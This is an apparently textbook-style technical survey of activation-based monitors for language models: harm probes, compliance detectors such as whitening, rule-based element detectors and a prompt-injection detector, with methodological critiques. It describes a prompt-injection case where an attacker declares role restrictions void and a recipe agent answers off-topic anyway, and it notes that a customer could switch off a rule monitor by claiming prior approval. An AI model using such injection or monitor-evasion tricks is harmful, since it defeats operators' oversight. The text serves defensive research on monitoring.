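If all 55 probes use the same harmless prompts, the first bracket is identical for all of them. It contains everything that distinguishes CategoricalHarmfulQA from Alpaca, whether that is harm or just phrasing. If it is much longer than the second bracket, the effective rank will be 1 even if the model represents weapons and scams quite differently. Trained probes need not equal the difference of means, but they are fitted to the same contrast. Subtracting the average weight vector before the decomposition would remove the shared part. In the toy example, that leaves (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which vary only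 along the second axis, the one that seemed unimportant before.

Other results in *Death by a Thousand Directions* suggest that the probes learned little that was specific to each kind of harm. Of the ten words that scored highest on the weapons probe at layer 16, nine were also in the top ten for the data-theft probe at layer 19. They included "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". When Shah and colleagues grouped similar weight vectors into clusters, the clusters matched the dataset's broader categories only about as well as chance. The average adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.0003.

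A low effective rank also does not mean that the model keeps its information about harm on one line. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction w from the activations,

x′ = x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] w,

and trained a second probe on what remained. These second probes still averaged 87% accuracy on Llama. The effective rank therefore describes the directions that one round of training happened to find, and the activations contained others that worked nearly as well.

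### What random labels can test

The random-label control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 needs some adapting here. Their probes classified words, so they gave each distinct word a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. They called this the *control task*, and defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The simplest equivalent for a probe that classifies whole texts is to shuffle the labels before training. Accuracy on new texts should then drop to about 50%. If it doesn't, the test is probably flawed, for example because it includes near-duplicates of the training texts.

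A better test of what the 55 harm probes learned than shuffling every label would be to shuffle only the category labels of the harmful questions and leave the harmless prompts alone. Each probe would still learn to tell harmful questions from ordinary instructions, so its accuracy might hardly change. If so, the original 90% would be evidence, at most, that the probes detect harm in general. Showing that the activations distinguish weapons from employment scams would require probes trained on one against the other.

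### Safe and unsafe within one domain

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, took their safe and unsafe prompts from the same domain. They used the PolyGuard benchmark, which covers law, finance, cybersecurity, code, education, human resources, regulation and social media. A probe that had only learned to recognise finance could not separate the safe finance prompts from the unsafe ones.

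Their method searches for the best layer before training the final probe. For each domain, they took 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts and computed a direction at every layer by linear discriminant analysis:

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the unsafe and safe prompts, and S measures how much activations vary within each class. This is essentially the corrected difference of means that Marks and Tegmark describe. Ermellino and colleagues then projected 100 further prompts onto each layer's direction, picked the layer with the highest AUROC, and trained a logistic regression or a support vector machine at that layer. They repeated this on four splits of the data. They used four small language models of up to 3 billion parameters and four encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't generate text.

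The search always chose a layer whose AUROC was within 0.015 of the best. A single layer was enough, and often many layers would have worked almost equally well. On the human resources prompts, for example, every layer of Llama-3.2-3B from the eighth onwards reached an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99.

Averaged over the two kinds of classifier, the Llama-3.2-3B probes had F1 scores of 0.99 for finance, 0.98 for law and 0.96 for both code and cybersecurity. They scored lower on social media, at 0.79 to 0.83, and on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech, at 0.74. Granite Guardian, the strongest of the ready-made safety classifiers on most PolyGuard domains, scored 0.88 for finance, 0.80 for law and 0.65 for code. But the probes had trained on 500 examples from each domain of the benchmark, while Ermellino and colleagues used the safety classifiers unmodified. The comparison therefore reflects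 the value of training on data from the benchmark as well as that of activations.

A second useful control is a classifier whose only input is which words a text contains. Ermellino and colleagues' results for the encoder BERT come close to this, though they did not set out to run such a control. BERT's layer 0 normally consists of the vectors it looks up for individual word pieces, before any layer has combined information between them, so a probe there can use vocabulary but very little context. The table compares this probe's AUROC with that of the best layer in Llama-3.2-3B.

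| Test data | BERT, layer 0 | Llama-3.2-3B, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Social media | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| ToxiGen | 0.73 | 0.83 |

In human resources and education, word choice alone separated safe from unsafe prompts almost completely. The later layers of a language model improved most on word choice in ToxiGen, where the hatred is often implicit and harder to detect from the words.

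These two studies provide direct evidence about harm but only indirect evidence about whether a probe can tell law from finance, or medicine from code. PolyGuard's design holds the domain fixed, and the 55 harm probes never had to separate one subject from another. Recognising a domain is probably easier than recognising harm, because subjects tend to have their own vocabularies. For the same reason, high accuracy from a "medical text" probe would mean little until someone had compared it with a classifier that uses only word counts.

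Ermellino and colleagues also claim that the model uses the direction they found. They took the activations of unsafe prompts that the probe had flagged, subtracted a multiple α of the unit vector ŵ = w/‖w‖, and ran the same probe on the results. At values of α below 4, nearly all the verdicts flipped to safe. Subtracting a random direction flipped almost none. They call this strong evidence that the direction is "causally implicated in the model's decision-making process".

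The result follows from the formula for the probe, whatever the model does:

w·(x − αŵ) + b = (w·x + b) − α‖w‖

The score falls steadily as α grows, so the verdict must flip once α is large enough. A random direction in a space of, say, 4,096 dimensions typically has an overlap of only 1/64 with ŵ, so it would need an α about 64 times as large, and half the time it would raise the score instead. The model never processes the altered activations, so the experiment cannot show whether it uses them. Random directions are an informative control only when the formula doesn't already determine the outcome, as when researchers alter activations and measure what the model then writes.

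### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues used test data that differed more from their training data. They trained their probes only on synthetic text and tested them on conversations and documents from six other sources.

McKenzie and colleagues first had GPT-4o write pairs of situations with the same subject and similar characters but different stakes. In the first situation of one pair, a teacher and her pupils discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea. In the second, a class loses interest in its compost project. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, varying the tone, length, style and language, and rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages rated 4 to 7 and those with uncertain ratings, which left about 8,000.

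They also removed messages dominated by words that gave away the label, which had been a problem in their first attempts. A classifier using word counts still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, relying on words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "delightful" and "whiskers" for low stakes. A high score on held-out synthetic messages would therefore have been weak evidence, and most of the evidence comes from the six outside test sets.

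| Test set | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations involving tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes. When people rated samples from the first, third, fourth and sixth sets, they agreed with GPT-4o 84–93% of the time and with each other 78–85% of the time. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, where many cases depend on cultural background. McKenzie and colleagues excluded ambiguous cases from the test sets, as they did from the training data, which makes them easier than live traffic.

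They compared six linear probes that differed in pooling. The attention probe, which they took forward, learns two directions. If xₛ is the activation for token s, its score before the sigmoid is

f = Σₛ aₛ (θᵥ·xₛ), where aₛ = exp(θ_q·xₛ) / Σₜ exp(θ_q·xₜ)

The direction θᵥ scores how high-stakes each token looks, and θ_q sets how much weight that score gets. The probe can therefore misclassify a message even when θᵥ scores its tokens correctly. In one message, the word "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes.

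The attention probe had a mean AUROC across the six test sets of 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B, so it performed only slightly worse on the smaller models. The comparison monitors were language models that were either fine-tuned on the same synthetic messages or just prompted for a verdict. The probe did about as well as monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The prompted Llama-3.3-70B did better, although McKenzie and colleagues give its mean AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

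The attention probe needs far less computation than even small monitor models. It uses 16,384 arithmetic operations per token. Llama-3.2-1B uses about 2 billion, or 120,000 times as many, and Llama-3.1-8B uses about 16 billion, or a million times as many. These ratios exclude the computation that produces the activations. The activations come from a far larger model, so the probe works from a richer representation of the conversation than an 8-billion-parameter monitor can produce.

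The average also combines very different results across test sets. On Aya Redteaming, the probes clearly beat every monitor except Llama-3.3-70B. On Mental Health, the probes did worse than nearly all the monitors, and McKenzie and colleagues say they do not know why. MT Samples was the only test set on which the probes caught a good share of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

As a text-only baseline, McKenzie and colleagues trained a support vector machine on word frequencies, with rarer words weighted more heavily. It did far worse than the attention probe on the outside test sets, though word counts had worked well on the training data. This is better evidence than either previous study provides that a probe has learned something beyond vocabulary. The probe still relied on vocabulary to some extent, as the false alarm over "emergency exit doors" shows.

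Adding 32 labelled examples from the same source as a test set improved the probes considerably, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues did not try the same extra training on the language-model monitors, which might also have improved. They combined the two kinds of monitor by passing the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. This gave about the same AUROC as running that model on every case.

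### What a curved boundary adds

All the probes so far are linear, apart from the weights that some pooling rules give to tokens. A linear probe can fail to detect a concept that depends on how two features combine. Suppose that one entry of an activation is +1 for an adult patient and −1 for a child, and another is +1 for an adult's dose and −1 for a child's. The dose is right when the two entries match and wrong when they differ. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, cannot classify all four combinations correctly. The square of the sum of the two entries is 4 when they match and 0 when they differ, so a probe that can square a projection can tell right doses from wrong ones.

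Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a probe from such terms. They averaged the activations of a prompt's tokens into one vector z and computed

score = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each later term projects z onto 64 learned directions, raises the results to the power k and adds them up with learned weights. A separate weight for every pair of entries would take about 29 million numbers on Gemma-3-27B, whose activations have 5,376 entries, and one for every triple would take 155 billion. The projections bring the whole polynomial down to 1.38 million, against 5,377 for the linear probe.

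Oldfield and colleagues trained the terms one at a time, starting with the linear probe and freezing each term before adding the next. An operator can therefore stop after any term and still have a working classifier, hence the name *truncated polynomial classifier*. The number of terms can also depend on the prompt. The monitor computes the linear score, converts it with the sigmoid, and stops if the result is below a cut-off τ or above 1 − τ. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. For example, if τ is 0.2 and a prompt has a linear score of 0.3, the sigmoid gives 0.57, which is between the cut-offs, so the monitor computes the squared term. If that term contributes −2, the score becomes −1.7 and the sigmoid gives 0.15, so the monitor passes the prompt as harmless without computing the remaining terms. With suitable cut-offs, this method often matched the full polynomial's performance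 while using only slightly more compute than a linear probe.

The probes were trained on WildGuardMix, which contains about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to deceive safety systems. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts as percentages.

| Model | Linear probe | Polynomial, all terms | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
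| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

These gains are small. With 1,700 test prompts, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, although comparing two probes on the same prompts is less noisy. The differences between data sources were much larger. Every probe scored above 95% on prompts held out from the training set, about 9 to 13 points higher than on the test set.

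Choosing a better layer could improve a linear probe as much as replacing it with a polynomial one. The polynomial probe's 1.24-point gain on Llama-3.2-3B was measured at layer 16. When Oldfield and colleagues tried more layers, the linear probe did best at layer 12, where it scored 84.62 and the polynomial probe scored 84.78. The linear probe at layer 12 also beat the full polynomial at layer 16. An operator would have chosen layer 12 without looking at the test set, because it was also the best layer on held-out training prompts.

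Curvature seems to matter more for some kinds of harm than for others. On Gemma, the full polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and about social stereotypes. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that the probes had not been trained on, it wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe, and caught 82% of toxic ones, compared with 79%. Oldfield and colleagues ran that comparison at a single layer of one model, so it is unclear how far the larger gain would carry over to others.

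## Tests of compliance with a written policy

Harm labels don't have to depend on the operator's rules. When Ermellino and colleagues separated safe from unsafe finance prompts, each prompt had one correct label regardless of who ran the model. A compliance label depends on the policy as well as the prompt, and sometimes on very small details of the policy.

Rachmil and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation from DynaBench, a benchmark by Hoover and colleagues that pairs dialogues with sets of rules. A landscaping firm authorises its assistant to grant discounts of up to 15% on request and to refuse anything larger. The assistant quotes $10,005, the customer offers $8,504, and the assistant declines. The benchmark labels this a violation because the customer wanted "about 15%" off. But a 15% discount brings the price to $8,504.25, so the request was 25 cents over the limit and, strictly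 speaking, the assistant was right to refuse. If the customer had offered $8,505, the same refusal would have broken the rule, yet no topic detector could tell the two conversations apart.

DynaBench covers 12 categories of policy, including transactions, information leakage and user experience. Over 90% of its dialogues have several turns. It contains both compliant and violating dialogues, so recognising the subject of a conversation is not enough to do well on it.

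### Scoring distance from compliant behaviour

Rachmil and colleagues measure how far an activation lies from the activations of compliant conversations and treat a large distance as a sign of a violation, rather than looking for a direction that separates compliance from violation. They reason that nobody can list every way of breaking a complicated policy, but examples of compliance are easy to produce.

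GPT-4o first wrote 100 contrasting examples for each policy category. Each consists of a rule, a customer's message, and a compliant or violating reply. One rule forbids the assistant to reveal the largest discount it can give. In the compliant reply, the assistant declines to name a figure, and in the violating reply, it says the maximum is 20%. GPT-5.1 then checked the labels and agreed with 98% of them. People who audited 100 examples without seeing the labels agreed with GPT-5.1 on 95.

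Next, they ran an open model on the examples, conditioned on the policy rules, and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. They set aside a fifth of the examples. From the compliant examples in the rest, they computed the mean activation μ and the covariance matrix. A principal component analysis of that matrix gives perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, ordered by the variance λⱼ of the compliant activations along each. The method keeps the first 15 and computes

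s = √[ Σⱼ (uⱼ·(x − μ))² / λⱼ ], for j = 1 to 15.

This is *activation whitening*. Dividing by the variance puts all 15 directions on the same scale, so a deviation counts for more along directions in which compliant conversations vary less.

Suppose there are only two directions, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5 among compliant cases. One reply deviates from the mean by (4, 0) and another by (0, 2). The first is further away in ordinary distance, but its score is 4/4 = 1, while the second scores 2/0.5 = 4. The second scores higher because compliant replies often deviate by four units along the first direction but almost never by two along the second.

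If the method kept every direction, the score would be the *Mahalanobis distance*, a standard measure of how unusual a point is relative to a set of data. This distance can't be computed here without some correction, because at most 80 compliant examples per category go into the covariance matrix. The estimated variance is therefore nonzero along at most 79 directions, while an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and the formula would divide by zero along the remaining directions. In the comparison by Rachmil and colleagues, a Mahalanobis detector reached an F1 of 67.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, against 82.2% for whitening with 15 components. A detector that measured the distance to the nearest compliant examples came close to whitening on that model (78.5%) but fell well behind it on Llama-3.1-8B (66.2% against 74.3%).

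However, dropping directions can cause the method to miss violations. If it kept only one direction in the toy example, it would keep the first, because compliant cases vary most along it. The second reply would then score 0 instead of 4 and would look compliant. The method assumes that violations show up along directions in which compliant conversations also vary substantially. The reported F1 scores suggest that they often do, and varying the number of components between 10 and 50 changed the result on Llama-3.1-8B by only a few points.

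The score is therefore a distance within a subspace, and no single direction could replace it. Replies at (0, 2) and (0, −2) both score 4, whereas a linear probe without a constant would give them opposite scores. Good results from whitening therefore don't show that the model has a "compliance direction". The method can also raise false alarms, since a reply that follows every rule in an unusual way can lie as far from the mean as a violation does.

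### Why "training-free" still needs labelled violations

Rachmil and colleagues call their method training-free because it never adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent. It still learns the mean, the variances and the 15 directions from the compliant examples. It also needs violations to choose the layer and set the threshold, and for this it uses the fifth of the examples that were set aside, or 20 per category.

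Twenty examples are a small sample for choosing among some 30 layers. If ten are compliant and ten are violations, the AUROC of a useless score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a mediocre layer can rank first by chance. The best layer also differs between policies. On Llama-3.1-8B, detection of information leakage was best in an early layer, with an AUROC of 0.93, while transactions reached 0.98 only late in the network. Using 750 examples per category raised F1 on Llama slightly, from 75.6% to 79.1%.

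The method uses the threshold that maximises Youden's statistic, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Suppose one threshold catches 90% of violations and flags 30% of compliant conversations, and another catches 55% and flags 1%. The statistic is 0.60 for the first and 0.54 for the second, so the method picks the first, which would give a support team far more false alarms than real violations if violations were rare. On DynaBench, the false-positive rates run from 0% to 83% depending on the category. The rate for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, is 41%. The extreme rates may come from categories with few dialogues, since two categories make up much of the test set. Rachmil and colleagues point out that an operator can move the threshold to meet a chosen false-positive rate, but leave tests at low rates to future work.

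### What the DynaBench scores measure

The table gives F1 scores on DynaBench. DynaGuard is a family of language models that Hoover and colleagues fine-tuned to judge dialogues against a policy supplied as text. The GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B judges also receive the policy as text but were not fine-tuned for this task.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whitening, best result (a Qwen model) | 86.0% |
| Whitening on the activations of DynaGuard-1.7B | 77.6% |
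| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 70.1% |
| Whitening on Mistral-7B | 66.8% |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-8B, all categories together | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 60.7% |
| Linear probes on Qwen3-8B, one per category | 44.7% |

The result for DynaGuard-1.7B is the most instructive because it compares two ways of using one model. Its written verdicts scored 65.2%, while whitening its activations scored 77.6%. Rachmil and colleagues interpret this kind of gain as a sign that a model's activations contain more information about compliance than its output shows. That may be right, but whitening also used labelled examples and a threshold for each policy category, while DynaGuard's verdicts were used without adjustment. Using the same examples to set a threshold on DynaGuard's own confidence would show how much of the gain comes from calibration.

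The linear probes' poor results also have more than one possible explanation. The probes used the same examples as the whitening method, and Rachmil and colleagues suggest that they needed more labelled violations. They may also have overfitted, since they had thousands of weights and only about 80 examples. Whitening uses 15 numbers per activation. Training a linear probe on those 15 numbers would show whether whitening does better because it measures distance or because it uses fewer dimensions.

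The monitor performed best, with an F1 of 0.82, when Rachmil and colleagues merged the 12 policy categories into four broad groups. F1 was 0.75 with separate statistics for each category and 0.67 with one set for all 12. At run time, the monitor picks the group whose mean activation is most similar to that of the new conversation, so part of the method is a topic detector that determines which standard of compliance applies.

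There is some reason to think the rest of it detects more than topic or style. GPT-4o's examples are mostly single exchanges, while the test dialogues are longer and come from a different source, so quirks of GPT-4o's writing are unlikely to explain the results. F1 was a little higher on dialogues of six turns or more (0.91) than on those of up to three (0.85). But the study does not include a test like the one in *LPG*, where changing the policy flips the correct label. A detector that responds to stubborn or indiscreet replies in general could do well on DynaBench and still fail that test.

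DynaBench also limits what can be learned from the scores about the model that wrote the replies. It supplies finished dialogues without access to the models behind them, so Rachmil and colleagues ran each dialogue through a second, open model and read that model's activations. The method therefore worked as a text classifier for whether a transcript kept to the rules, and the scores provide no evidence about whether the original model represented its own reply as a violation. This may not matter to an operator who only wants to catch violations, but it does matter to anyone who hopes to detect a violation in the model's own processing.

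Speed also depends on whether a second model is used. Reading activations that the responding model has already computed adds 0.03–0.05 seconds per conversation. The DynaBench scores, however, come from using a second model, which takes 0.92–0.98 seconds. That is still faster than GPT-4o-mini, at 1.47 seconds, or DynaGuard-8B, at 2.71.

Rachmil and colleagues also found that the method worked worst on Mistral-7B, which does poorly on benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests. They suggest that better-aligned models separate compliance from violation more clearly, but five models are too few to establish this. Mistral-7B is also the oldest of the five, so it may simply understand the policies less well.

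### Airline agents

τ-bench tests agents that serve customers by calling tools, for example to look up and change flight bookings under an airline's rules. Rachmil and colleagues used it to see whether whitening carries over to messier records, which contain tool calls, database responses and errors. One agent repeatedly called a tool named "think" that didn't exist. τ-bench counts this as a fault, but the agent had respected the airline's limits on passengers and payment methods, and the whitening detector correctly classified the record as compliant.

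They found only 25 records with policy violations and paired them with 25 compliant ones. Whitening ranked the records well, with an AUROC of 0.87, though the standard error is about 0.05 because there were so few cases. At the threshold carried over from calibration, F1 was just 0.67, and GPT-4o-mini did better. A monitor that flagged every record in a balanced set would also get an F1 of 0.67, since its precision would be 50% and its true-positive rate 100%.

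Adjusting the threshold fixed most of this. F1 rose to 0.86 with 14 labelled records from the new setting and to 0.87 with 50. There were only 50 records in all, so the 0.87 was probably measured on the same cases used to choose the threshold, and the smaller calibration sets may overlap with the test cases too. The ranking seems to have carried over from chat to airline agents, but the threshold needed adjusting, so an operator would need labelled cases from each new deployment before trusting the alarm.

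### Policies as logical rules

Whitening produces a score but doesn't explain it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) proposes breaking a policy into parts that people can read. It trains a detector for 23 *cognitive elements*, which are small units of behaviour or subject matter such as threatening someone, creating content, discussing taxation, or directing a user to click on something. Operators then combine the elements into rules with AND, OR and NOT.

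To train the detector, they had GPT-4.1 write several hundred short texts for each element. They then asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about that element, and recorded the output of its attention mechanism for the tokens it generated. For Mistral-7B, they used layers 13 to 26. A small recurrent network takes these activations in segments of five tokens and produces a separate probability for each element, so it can detect several at once. Its success shows that the elements can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show that each element has a direction, because the network isn't linear.

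Their rule against phishing reads:

`refuse if task:creating_content AND (directive:click OR directive:grant OR directive:personal_information)`

As a formula over the numbered elements, this is c₈ ∧ (c₂ ∨ c₆ ∨ c₂₀). The two versions don't quite match, because c₆ is the element for asking a user to provide information, and asking a user to grant access is c₅. A reviewer can at least catch such a slip by reading the rule, which nobody could do with a probe's weights.

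An element counts as present if its probability crosses a threshold anywhere in the window the monitor examines. In most of the experiments, that window was the whole conversation. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the detector's highest probabilities in three conversations are as follows.

| Element | Fake bank email | Club newsletter | Advice on spotting phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create content (c₈) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
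| Direct the user to click (c₂) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Direct the user to provide something (c₆) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Personal information (c₂₀) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Rule fires | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule blocks the fake email and allows the advice, whereas a phishing detector that had learned to recognize the topic might flag both. The rule also blocks a newsletter that invites members to click through to some photographs. The detector applies the rule correctly there, but the rule is too broad. An operator could narrow it to messages that ask for personal information as well as a click.

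The monitor can also give a graded score to a rule that requires several elements, by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities. The rule for tax scams requires both a threat and the subject of taxation. If both have a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9. If taxation has a probability of 0.9 but a threat has only 0.04, the score is √(0.9 × 0.04), or 0.19. An ordinary average would give 0.47, because it lets a high probability for one element compensate more for a low probability for another.

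Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine rules, on phishing, racist content, election propaganda, romance scams and similar misuse. For each rule, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 harmless conversations on related subjects and 150 that broke the rule, 50 of which were reserved for calibration. With Mistral-7B, the system averaged an AUROC of 0.99, and no rule had a false-positive rate above 2%. For comparison, they trained a classifier on activations from whole categories of misuse. It flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while the phishing rule flagged none.

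The system raised more false alarms than the comparison classifier on ordinary conversations. It flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat, a collection of exchanges between users and assistants, and 0.8% of those from a set of everyday dialogues, while the classifier flagged 3% and 0%. The rules are precise on harmless conversations close to the misuse they describe, but much of a company's traffic looks more like UltraChat. The false alarms may occur because a rule's elements don't have to be connected. If a user asks for a poem and receives instructions to click on a menu an hour later, the two together satisfy the phishing rule.

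GPT-4.1 also wrote both the training texts and the main test conversations, which may make the test easier. Other tests used outside data, with new elements and rules that an automated tool created from a description of the task. The resulting monitors caught 76% of phishing cases in one dataset, 97% of political-risk cases in another, and 91% and 98% of two kinds of hate speech in ToxiGen. Rozenfeld and colleagues give no false-positive rates for these monitors, so it is hard to know how selective they were.

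In the main test, reading the activations had no clear advantage over reading the text. GPT-4 caught 94% of violations on average when given the conversation and the definitions behind the rules, the same as the rule-based monitor. Without the definitions, it still caught 92%. GPT-4 did much worse when Rozenfeld and colleagues padded the harmful content with unrelated chatter, catching only 12% of conversations that encouraged delusions. The rule-based monitor still caught more than 85% in every category.

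These nine rules are also closer to harm categories than to an organisation's own policies. AND, OR and NOT can't express limits such as a discount of "up to 15%" or a refund within 30 days, unless someone trains an element that already contains the number. But these operators suit a rule such as "never discuss elections in content written for customers", which a general harm detector wouldn't be built to enforce.

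### Reading whether a request is out of bounds

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, return to a plain direction. They study agents built for one purpose, such as RecipeMaster, whose system prompt forbids it to answer anything unrelated to recipes. Attackers use *prompt injection*, which here means wrapping a forbidden question in text designed to override the system prompt. In one example, the attacker says that the role restrictions no longer apply and asks for a reason to recycle. The agent replies that recycling is outside its scope as Recipe Master, then gives a reason anyway. This suggested to Wang and colleagues that the model might still register the conflict when the attack succeeds.

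To find a direction at each layer, they take 30 forbidden and 30 permitted questions and compute the difference between their mean activations at the last input token. The score at each layer is the projection of a new activation onto that layer's direction. They keep the layers where forbidden and permitted questions are at least as far apart as in the last layer, and add up the scores across those layers by the trapezoidal rule. They set the threshold so that it flags at most one of 100 permitted questions. They use no examples of attacks to compute the directions or set the threshold.

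On RecipeMaster, built with three different models, the detector missed at most 0.33% of any kind of attack. Its false-positive rates on new questions were 0.34%, 0.85% and 2.68%, so one exceeded the 1% target. Prompt-Guard-2, a trained detector from Meta, raised no false alarms but missed over 90% of attacks that fake the completion of the agent's task.

For RecipeMaster, however, a forbidden question is one that isn't about recipes, so a direction that only detects whether a question is about food might work just as well. To help rule this out, Wang and colleagues used the RecipeMaster directions to monitor TripPlanner, a travel agent. If the directions measured only whether a question was about food, the detector should flag permitted travel questions as often as forbidden questions on other non-food topics. Instead, its false-positive rate was 2.04% on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26% on Qwen2.5-7B.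 It missed at most 1.33% of attacks, except for one type on Llama, where it missed 24.67%. The directions must therefore carry some information about how a question relates to the agent's instructions.

The scores may reflect an approaching refusal. When Wang and colleagues converted the Llama directions into the words they make more likely, they found "irrelevant" and "outside", but also "sorry", "unable" and "cannot". Their choice of test questions also makes this explanation plausible, because they kept forbidden questions only if the agent refused them without an attack, and permitted questions only if the agent answered. The questions that break the policy are therefore exactly those the agent refuses when not under attack, so no analysis of the scores in this data could separate breaking the policy from prompting a refusal.

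The near-zero miss rates apply only to attacks built on questions that the model already treats as out of bounds. If the model misapplies a rule and answers a forbidden question, the refusal signal may be absent. The selection removed these cases from the test, although they are where an operator would most need a separate monitor.

Two other agents come closer to testing rules rather than topics. CareerCounselor must never reveal its system prompt. LineMonitor may read data from a factory's production line but not change it, so permitted and forbidden requests concern the same production line. The detector caught every attack on both agents, with false-positive rates of 1.34% and 3.67%. However, verbs such as "show" and "modify" might separate much of the LineMonitor data, so a comparison with a classifier based on word counts would have been useful.

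The detector evaluates the request before the agent replies, so it doesn't measure compliance as DynaBench defines it. An agent that refuses a forbidden request has complied with its policy, but the detector still flags the request.

### When the policy changes overnight

Suppose the shop in the earlier example, which lets its assistant approve refunds, decides that starting tomorrow a staff member must approve each refund.

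The whitening monitor's statistics are now out of date. Its compliant examples include replies that approve refunds, so such replies lie close to the mean and get low scores. Adding the new rule to the model's input might shift their activations, but the old threshold might not detect the shift. The operator should generate new examples and recompute everything. Rachmil and colleagues estimate that this takes under three minutes of computation per policy category, and that set-up for 12 categories costs about $23 in total. Checking that the generated examples reflect the new rule correctly could easily take longer than the computation.

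If a rule-based monitor already had suitable elements, it could switch within seconds by adopting a rule such as "refuse if the assistant approves a refund AND NOT staff approval". Otherwise, someone would have to produce several hundred texts for each new element and retrain the detector. If the element for staff approval responds to any mention of approval, a customer could also turn off the alarm for the rest of the conversation by writing "your manager has already approved this".

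The detector of Wang and colleagues isn't suited to this change, because customers may ask for refunds under both policies and the violation occurs in the reply, after the detector has run. It would suit a change such as barring the assistant from answering questions about electrical goods. The new system prompt would alter the activations immediately, and the operator could find a new direction from 30 pairs of questions and set the threshold with another 100 permitted questions. Using the old direction in the meantime would be risky, given the attacks it missed on Llama after the move between agents.

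| | Whitening | Rules over elements | Direction for forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | The conversation, including the reply | Behaviour and topics as the model writes | The request |
| Needed after a change | New compliant and violating examples for the category | A new rule, plus training data for any missing element | About 30 pairs of requests and 100 permitted ones |
| Numerical limits, such as 15% | Possible in principle | Only if an element contains the limit | Possible in principle, for limits on requests |
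| Explanation of an alarm | A distance | The rule and the tokens that triggered it | A projection score |

When the policy changes, a language model that takes the policy as text needs only the new text. This is its main advantage over all three, although each judgement takes more compute. An operator could use such a judge as soon as the new rule takes effect, and could also have it label real conversations under that rule until there were enough to recalibrate a monitor that uses less compute.

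## Finding directions without labels: sparse autoencoders and text descriptions

Every monitor described so far needs someone to decide in advance what to look for and supply examples of it, as GAVEL's developers did for each of their 23 elements. *Dictionary learning* needs only unlabelled activations. It rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, some of those directions may correspond to the model's features. Engels and colleagues used one form of dictionary learning, sparse autoencoders, to find the circles of days and months.

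### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, turns an activation x into a long list of strengths, one for each dictionary entry, and the decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of entry i, eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for it, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

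L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few entries. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the dictionary has three entries, and all constants are zero. The table shows what the encoder does with the activation (4.2, 1.6).

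| Dictionary entry | Direction d | Encoder weights e | e·x | Strength z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 3 | 3 |
| Formality | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 2 | 2 |
| Cooking | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | −4.32 | 0 |

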